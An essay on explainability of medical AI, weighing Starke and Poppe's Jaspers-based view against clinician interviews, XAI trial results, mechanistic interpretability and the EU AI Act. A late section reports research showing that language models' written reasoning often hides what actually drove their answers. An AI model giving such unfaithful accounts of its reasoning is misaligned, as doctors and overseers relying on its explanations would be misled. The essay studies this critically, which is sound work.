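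*Making AI Intelligible* (Cappelen and Dever 2021) uses an invented case to show how little a complete account of an AI system may help. Lucie applies for a mortgage, and an AI system called SmartCredit gives her a credit score of 550, which is very poor. The bank shows her the network's ten layers of 128 neurons and its roughly 150,000 connections. It explains that the programmers trained the network on millions of old cases until its scores came close to those of human assessors. It also lets her watch the network calculate 550 from about 100,000 numbers. Lucie still doesn't know why she got that score. She wants to know whether it was because of her low income, some late credit card payments in her early twenties, or the fans of French film she follows on Twitter.

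A human assessor could have told Lucie that the late payments were the reason without knowing anything about his own neurons. So nobody being able to follow a network's calculations does not by itself rule out the kind of answer she wants. But someone would have to show that parts of the calculation stand for things like late payments, and the bank insists that no single neuron's output means anything on its own.

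The case is a problem for Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher, since the calculation that Lucie watches is close to their deductive explanation. It is also a problem for Starke and Poppe, because the bank tells her the training history as well. Cappelen and Dever start from the idea that SmartCredit's outputs are about credit risk because of the system's causal history, so the old cases help to determine what the number 550 means, but not why Lucie received it. A patient who learns where and on whom developers trained a diagnostic program may still not know why it gave the result it did.

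### Human terms for machines

Starke and Poppe devote a section of their paper to the objection that they anthropomorphise AI by ascribing human mental states or traits to it. In one of the three versions they quote, Matthew DeCamp and Jon Tilburt argued in 2019 that trust involves human thoughts and motives, and that people corrupt their own values when they trust a machine, which has neither. In another, David Watson warned the same year that algorithms "are not 'just like us'" and that pretending otherwise can have serious ethical consequences.

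Diane Proudfoot raised a different problem in 2011, which she calls the forensic problem of anthropomorphism. A researcher who ascribes joy to a robot vacuum cleaner is an unreliable judge of whether machines are intelligent. A doctor who finds a classifier's mistakes natural because she pictures it as a junior colleague might be equally unreliable in judging why it made them.

Starke and Poppe reply pragmatically that people should keep human terms where they are useful. Such terms are hard to avoid, and Proudfoot herself points out that critics who call algorithms stupid are using one. A comparison may be useful even if it is false, and Starke and Poppe call such comparisons "felicitous falsehoods", a phrase they borrow from the philosopher Catherine Elgin. They accept that other tasks require an accurate picture of the system.

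As evidence, they cite a 2019 study by Nathan Bos and colleagues, in which people predicted whether a high-performing image classifier would label a picture correctly. Participants often referred, openly or implicitly, to what they could see themselves, and the researchers concluded that this strategy was effective. They also found signs that participants distinguished their own abilities from the classifier's, which suggests that people can compare the classifier with themselves without believing that it sees as a person does. Bos and colleagues called for more studies of when the strategy works.

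The study partly answers Proudfoot's worry, because predictions can be scored. If people who imagine themselves in the classifier's place predict its successes well, their method has passed a test, whatever they believe about its mind. But a good classifier usually succeeds on pictures that are clear to people, so its successes may be the easiest thing for this method to predict. In a clinic, the harmful cases are those in which the picture looks clear to the doctor but the model gets it wrong, and she can't foresee the error by looking at the picture herself.

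The pragmatic reply is weaker against DeCamp and Tilburt. They object to what happens to people's idea of trust, and better predictions would not change that. Starke and Poppe would do better to stop picturing the machine as a colleague when they discuss trust, and to base trust on the evidence about the system and the conduct of the people responsible for it.

### Whether to keep the distinction

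Starke and Poppe note that Joseph Gough has called for psychiatry to abandon the distinction between explaining and understanding. They then turn to questions about causality that they consider more important for their argument. But if Gough is right, the framework they borrowed from psychiatry does not work even there.

Gough finds that none of the traditional reasons for the distinction justifies using it in psychiatry. Historians may seek insight into human life instead of general laws, but psychiatrists should help people who are ill. Historians may also study events that happen only once, but whether an event can recur depends on how someone describes it. A particular man's first depression happens once, while people become depressed all the time, and a psychiatrist should be interested in both.

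Gough accepts that people can empathise with someone who has schizophrenia but not with a subatomic particle, and he sees great merit in Jaspers' attempt to make empathy rigorous. But he denies that psychiatrists should therefore keep what they learn through empathy apart from what they learn from biology.

His best evidence is the Capgras delusion, which Jaspers' scheme would class as impossible to understand. Seeing a spouse's face normally sets off an emotional response in the body. According to an influential theory, people with this delusion have lost that response. The face looks exactly right but they feel nothing, and it occurs to them that the person might be an impostor. Most people would dismiss this thought as absurd, but these patients don't, often because of damage to a part of the brain that controls attention. Someone who knows this can begin to imagine how the belief arose,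 so facts about the brain have made the patient easier to understand, which Jaspers had ruled out.

Gough also denies that Jaspers was a pluralist about method. Jaspers allowed only two methods, one for the natural sciences and one for the human sciences. Gough thinks this makes him no more a forerunner of pluralism than Descartes, who divided the world into mind and matter. The objection applies to Starke and Poppe too, because they end their argument by quoting Jaspers in support of "methodological pluralism".

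Starke and Poppe can answer it more easily than Jaspers could, because they don't need his ban on mixing explanation and understanding. Their proposal to use understanding to suggest causal hypotheses is close to the integration that Gough recommends. But Gough's example works because a patient with the Capgras delusion has experiences, which facts about the brain help others to imagine. As far as anyone can tell, a melanoma classifier has no experiences. If empathy is what remains of Jaspers' understanding, we can't understand the classifier in that sense any more than we can a subatomic particle.

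### Is the account of Watson an act of understanding?

Starke and Poppe hold that people can understand Watson's disagreement with Asian specialists through its American training. But understanding in Jaspers' sense draws on empathy with a mind, and it is not clear what role empathy plays here. This doubt comes from analyzing the paper's main example, not from a published critic.

Part of the story does involve minds. Doctors in New York preferred certain treatments, presumably because they had trained with them and seen them work, and another doctor can easily put herself in their place. The rest is mechanical and applies a general rule about training data to a particular case, as with the melanoma classifier. If a clock set in New York shows the wrong time in Seoul, anyone who knows where it was set can make sense of the error at once, without empathy.

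Hoerl's reading, on which understanding concerns singular causation, does not obviously help. Watson's agreement rate describes a tendency across many patients. If a patient in Seoul asks why the program recommended this drug for her, the answer "because doctors in New York trained it" leaves her in Lucie's position. Starke and Poppe might reply that training a program is itself a particular event with particular effects. It is, but so is a frost that cracks a particular pipe. Hoerl was describing how one mental event arises from another, so an account does not count as understanding just because it cites a singular cause.

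The feeling that the account is immediately plausible doesn't help much either. If Watson had agreed with Korean specialists in 90% of cases, that would have seemed natural too, since oncologists in both countries read many of the same journals.

The best defence is that people understand the builders of a system, and the system only as their product. Dilthey thought that we can understand what people make by reconstructing the mental life behind it. A reader can understand why a hospital admission form has three questions about allergies by imagining what the people who wrote it feared. Someone can understand in the same way why Optum's developers used cost as a stand-in for need, perhaps because they already had the figures and sicker patients usually cost more. Such an account, like the ImageNet genealogy, avoids the charge of anthropomorphism because it attributes mental states only to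 humans.

On this defence, the word "understanding" adds to "skewed training data" by directing attention to what people wanted and took for granted when they chose the data, and so to choices they could have made differently. But understanding these choices covers only part of what a deep learning model does, since models also pick up regularities that nobody chose or noticed. Suppose doctors lay a ruler mostly beside moles that worry them, to see whether the mole grows. Their habit is easy to understand, but a classifier trained on their photographs may give a high melanoma score to any mole with a ruler next to it. Someone who knows the habit can suspect this, but to find out, she has to photograph the same mole with and without the ruler and compare the scores.

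## What the evidence says about clinicians' needs and neural network interpretability

### What clinicians ask for

Starke and Poppe's claim that training history helps doctors more than technical details is partly a claim about what doctors want to know. Schopp, Starke and Ienca (2025) have since explored that question in *Clinician perspectives on explainability in AI-driven closed-loop neurotechnology*. They interviewed 20 clinicians in Germany and Switzerland (13 neurologists, five neurosurgeons and two psychiatrists). All work with devices that record brain activity and adjust their own stimulation in response, such as some brain implants for Parkinson's disease.

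Nine of the 20 interviewees saw little value in technical details such as the type of algorithm or the number of layers. Eleven were most concerned about the output, including whether it was safe and helped patients. Four doubted that training data could cover the full range of symptoms, since symptoms such as tremor vary widely between patients. The interviewees wanted to know whether a system had been trained on data from patients like theirs. Only three brought up explainable AI methods unprompted.

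The interviews support Starke and Poppe's view of architecture more clearly than their view of training history, which concerned fewer clinicians than the output did. But the numbers reflect only who raised a topic in an interview of about half an hour. Eighteen of the 20 interviewees were men, because only two of the 26 women the researchers contacted agreed to take part. AI is still rare in these devices, so many interviewees were probably imagining systems they had never used. Doctors in other fields may want different things, because they can usually read a model's inputs, such as blood pressure, whereas few can read a raw brain recording.

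One interviewee described a project in which a hormone level was statistically significant for an algorithm's prediction. The data scientist liked this result, but the clinician called it "complete nonsense", because the hormone level was only a proxy for a medication that very sick patients received. This is a better example of Starke and Poppe's combination than Watson. Finding the problem required knowing both that the prediction depended on the hormone level, which feature attribution can show, and why doctors gave those patients the drug. The case therefore also suggests that XAI methods can be useful even if few clinicians ask for them.

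Clinicians may not know what they need until they use a system. For *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?*, Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues (2026) followed a Norwegian team for 18 months as it developed a model that predicts an infant's risk of cerebral palsy from a three-minute video. The developers first asked clinicians what explanations they would want and got no useful answers. They then ran the model on nine infants and showed three clinicians each prediction after the clinicians had decided on further care.

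For the second infant, the model predicted a risk of 1%, but the clinicians were slightly worried. One of them asked if she could see what the model had detected in the video. The developers therefore added a graph of the predicted risk for every five-second stretch, and the clinicians used it to find and rewatch the highest-risk stretches. In the third infant's video, these stretches showed a clenched fist, which can be a sign of cerebral palsy but is usually harmless on its own. For the eighth infant, the model predicted a risk of 76%, but the clinicians thought the risk was low. One of them rewatched the video and further assessed the infant's movements. They still saw no clear signs but decided to watch the child more closely.

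The graph showed the clinicians where to look, and they judged the infant's movements themselves. It did not show them how the model was trained or how it worked internally. Starke and Poppe's scheme does not obviously account for this kind of help, which adds neither to a causal rule about the model nor to an understanding of how the model came to be. However, Sporsem and colleagues studied how the clinicians came to trust the system, not whether its predictions were right.

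Developers of neurotechnology rarely offer explanations. Schopp, Starke and Ienca (2026), in *Explainability in AI-enabled medical neurotechnology*, reviewed 161 studies and found XAI methods in only 14, mostly feature attribution. Some obstacles are practical, since implants have little memory, energy or computing power to spare. In an earlier interview study, *Explainability as fig leaf?*, Starke and other colleagues found experts divided over the value of explainability in psychiatry. Some feared that it could hide poor data collection, which would be a reasonable concern for a hospital that receives a heat map but no account of where the data came from.

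### Trust, confidence and accuracy

An explanation can make a doctor trust a system more, or feel more confident in a diagnosis, without improving the diagnosis. Researchers have often measured only trust or confidence. Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*, examined 82 studies in which people used explanations from a working AI system. About 30 measured trust, and 23 measured how well people did their task. About half of the purely quantitative studies were small, with 16 participants or fewer.

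The larger experiments give mixed results. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) covers only studies with at least 30 health professionals. Thirteen of these tested whether explanations improved performance. Five found an improvement, six found no effect, and two found that people did worse than with unexplained AI. In three studies, explanations made clinicians more likely to accept wrong advice.

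The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* is more favourable, with better diagnostic performance in 23 of 34 studies. But many of those studies compared doctors before and after they received help. In one, accuracy rose from 82.5% to 88.5% when doctors got both an AI diagnosis and a map explaining it. The diagnosis alone might have produced the whole gain, so this comparison cannot show whether the map helped.

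Two older experiments shaped this debate. In 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure. Predictions from a deliberately biased model lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) recounts that accuracy still fell by 9.1 points when the predictions came with explanations, so the explanations did little to prevent the harm. In 2024, Tirtha Chanda and colleagues found that explanations of melanoma diagnoses raised dermatologists' trust and confidence but did not significantly improve their accuracy.

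In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues repeated their earlier comparison with a better classifier and simpler explanations. They had 76 dermatologists each diagnose 16 images, half of them melanomas and half harmless moles. The dermatologists first saw only the classifier's diagnosis. In a second phase, they saw the same images with an explanation that named a characteristic dermatologists use and marked where it appeared. Their accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7%.

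The gain is real but small, about one more correct diagnosis for every two dermatologists. Thirty-four of them improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. Everyone saw the explanations second, so practice may account for part of the gain, although Chanda and colleagues think the dermatologists are unlikely to have remembered the images well. The classifier also has separate outputs for the diagnosis and the characteristics, so an explanation can include a characteristic that is in the image but was not the reason for the diagnosis.

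Doctors' reports of their trust are also a poor guide to what they do. *Healthcare AI, explainability, and the human-machine relationship* describes an experiment by Myura Nagendran and colleagues in which AI advice strongly influenced doctors' prescriptions, but explained advice influenced them no more than unexplained advice. The influence doctors attributed to the explanations did not correlate with the explanations' actual influence. *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine* summarises an experiment on diagnosing strep throat remotely, in which doctors agreed more with the AI system while reporting less trust in it. Explanations can also raise people's confidence without making them more accurate. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants' accuracy was 49.8% when they saw only the AI's answer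 and 48.8% once they had also seen an explanation, yet their confidence went up.

Few of these results bear directly on Starke and Poppe's own suggestions. The evidence on prototypes is mixed. The imaging review reports a study in which example-based explanations raised accuracy from 78.8% to 80.9%. But *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) describes a 2024 study of radiologists in which explanations based on the features of the individual image worked better than prototype-based ones.

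To test properly whether knowing a model's training history helps clinicians, researchers would need to tell half of a group of dermatologists that a melanoma classifier had learned only from light skin, then compare how often each half accepted its mistakes on dark skin. Neither Jabbour's nor Chanda's experiment did this. Such a test should include patients, whom Starke and Poppe also hope to help, because the people who most need an accessible account may also be the most easily misled by one. In dermatology experiments by Xu and colleagues, summarised in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026), lay people who saw explanations were more likely to follow the AI uncritically, while experienced doctors were better at resisting wrong advice.

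### Trusting what matches a gut feeling

Clinicians interviewed by Schopp and colleagues were more likely to trust a system if its recommendations agreed with their clinical reasoning or "gut feeling". Doctors in *Primary Care Doctors' Perspectives and Experiences With a Chest X-Ray AI Triage* likewise gained confidence when the program's results matched their own readings, though some also asked about its measured error rates. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues similarly found studies linking trust and confidence to whether an explanation contained what the user had expected.

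Jaspers warned that a connection can be self-evident and still not hold, as with gloomy weather and suicide. Doctors who trust a program's output because it feels right seem to make the same mistake. Agreement between a doctor and a program, however, can be evidence in a way that a feeling of plausibility is not. If a doctor and a program each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated, they will both be right in 64% of cases and both wrong in 4%, so when they agree, they are right about 94% of the time.

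But their mistakes may well be related. If the program learned from the diagnoses of doctors with the same training, it may make the same mistakes they do. In the extreme case, both are always wrong together, and agreement adds nothing to the original 80%. Training history can show whether the program is an independent second opinion.

A high rate of agreement can also make a program look better than it is. Nine out of ten infants in the Norwegian screening programme do not have cerebral palsy. A program that called every infant low-risk would agree with good clinicians about 90% of the time but miss every child who needed treatment. Jaspers' warning applies to a doctor who stops checking because a program usually agrees with her. The Norwegian clinicians avoided this with the eighth infant by treating the disagreement as a reason to examine the child again.

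### Looking inside the model

When Starke and Poppe wrote, most explanations of neural networks were scores assigned to inputs. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to identify the internal parts of a network and test what they do by changing them. They often look for features, which are patterns of activity across many neurons that stand for something recognisable. Such features might answer the bank in Cappelen and Dever's example, which insisted that no single neuron's output meant anything, because late credit card payments could correspond to a pattern across many neurons.

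Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced a diagnostic answer in this way in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They gave the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku the case of a woman 30 weeks pregnant with pain under her right ribs, a headache, high blood pressure and slightly abnormal liver tests. When they asked which other symptom to check for, the model suggested visual disturbances. The researchers found active features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, although the term appeared in neither the question nor the answer. When they suppressed these features, the model suggested a symptom that fitted a different diagnosis.

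This is much better evidence than a heat map, because the researchers changed the suspected cause and saw the answer change. It also complicates Starke and Poppe's use of Hoerl, who linked understanding to singular causation. Lindsey and colleagues established by experiment why a model gave one particular answer, without empathy or any appeal to how the model had been trained. So for a neural network, a singular causal claim can come from the same kind of intervention that scientists use to find general rules.

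Researchers may also be able to find general rules. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Psychopathological Computations in Large Language Models*, searched 12 language models for features corresponding to symptoms of depression and mania, such as guilt and grandiosity. They then had each model answer the same 30 questions 50 times, basing each answer on its previous answers to the other questions. For the first 25 rounds, they strengthened one feature. Related features also became more active, and many stayed active after the researchers stopped. Features for depression mostly activated one another, as did those for mania.

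Researchers found these regularities through repeated observation and intervention, which comes close to what Jaspers meant by explaining. The findings don't show that the models suffer, and Lee and colleagues don't assume that they do. They also provide little evidence about diagnostic software, because the researchers chose the 12 symptoms in advance and trained a tool to find them in general-purpose language models. With a melanoma classifier, nobody may know in advance which features matter.

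Such experiments weaken Starke and Poppe's reason for turning to psychiatry, which was that full causal accounts are out of reach in both fields. Schulz and Scheuber (2026) point out in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* that researchers can copy a machine exactly, record its every input and intervene directly on its internal variables, none of which is possible with a patient. Researchers can therefore test whether an experience changed a machine by comparing it with a copy that did not have that experience.

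The same method could test whether a model's training history explains its behavior. A developer could train one melanoma classifier on light skin only and another, starting from the same weights, on a mix of skin tones. If only the first failed on dark skin, the choice of images would be the cause. The hypothesis would have come from understanding, as Starke and Poppe proposed. But hospitals usually can't do this with a product they have bought, and retraining a very large model may cost too much even for its developer. For many users, the situation will still resemble psychiatry, because they lack access to the model and the means to experiment on it.

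### When a model writes its own reasons

A language model can also write out reasons for its diagnosis, which look like the explanation a colleague would give and are much easier to read than a list of features. But *Explainability of Large Language Models* (2025) stresses that in medicine an explanation must be faithful, meaning that it accurately reflects the reasons behind the model's decision.

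Written reasons often fail this test. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints about the answer to multiple-choice questions. When a model changed its answer to match the hint, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did in about 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. Lindsey and colleagues found a simpler mismatch when they asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59. It described carrying the one, but inside the model, one path had estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out its last digit.

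Schulz and Scheuber suggest how this can happen. In an earlier study, GPT-4 had scored as anxious on a questionnaire after reading stories of trauma, and less so after relaxation texts. Schulz and Scheuber asked three models from other developers what a person would score after reading the same texts, and the models predicted the size of both changes. GPT-4's answers could therefore have come from what people have written about anxiety, without any process in the model that resembles anxiety. Schulz and Scheuber also audited 43 studies, and none of those that used a model trained on text had ruled out this explanation.

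A written justification for a diagnosis raises the same problem. Medical textbooks contain many good reasons for diagnosing pre-eclampsia, so a model can produce them whatever led to its answer. Jaspers' distinction between understanding and interpretation is useful here because a doctor who finds the reasons convincing has learned that someone could sensibly reach the diagnosis that way, but not whether the model did. To find that out, someone has to test the model, for example by removing the high blood pressure from the case and seeing whether the diagnosis changes. The reasons may still be medically useful, since the doctor can check them against the patient.

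Little of this research reaches clinicians in a form they can use. Lindsey and colleagues wrote that their method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even a short prompt could take hours to analyse. Researchers did not trace a network's internal features in this way in any of the 14 studies with XAI methods in Schopp and colleagues' review. The Norwegian developers, two of whom specialised in XAI, spent a long time trying to explain their model before a simple graph of its output proved more useful to clinicians. For now, mechanistic interpretability is mainly a tool for developers and researchers, who could use it to find a fault and then tell doctors in ordinary language when to be careful.

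### What the EU AI Act requires

European law requires something closer to such usable information than to a full causal account. Article 13 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must describe a system's accuracy and known risks and, where appropriate, its performance on particular groups of people and relevant facts about its training data. A provider that told hospitals that its data lacked dark-skinned patients would be doing much of what Starke and Poppe recommend.

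Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of a decision that significantly affects them, including the role an AI system played in it. Schopp and colleagues advise developers of neurotechnology to prepare for this article, but it covers only uses listed in the Act, such as the triage of emergency patients. It does not cover software that counts as high-risk only because it is a medical device, as many diagnostic programs do.

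Both articles were originally due to apply to the listed uses from August 2026, and Article 13 was due to apply to AI in medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, including Article 13, until as late as December 2027 for the listed uses and August 2028 for medical devices.
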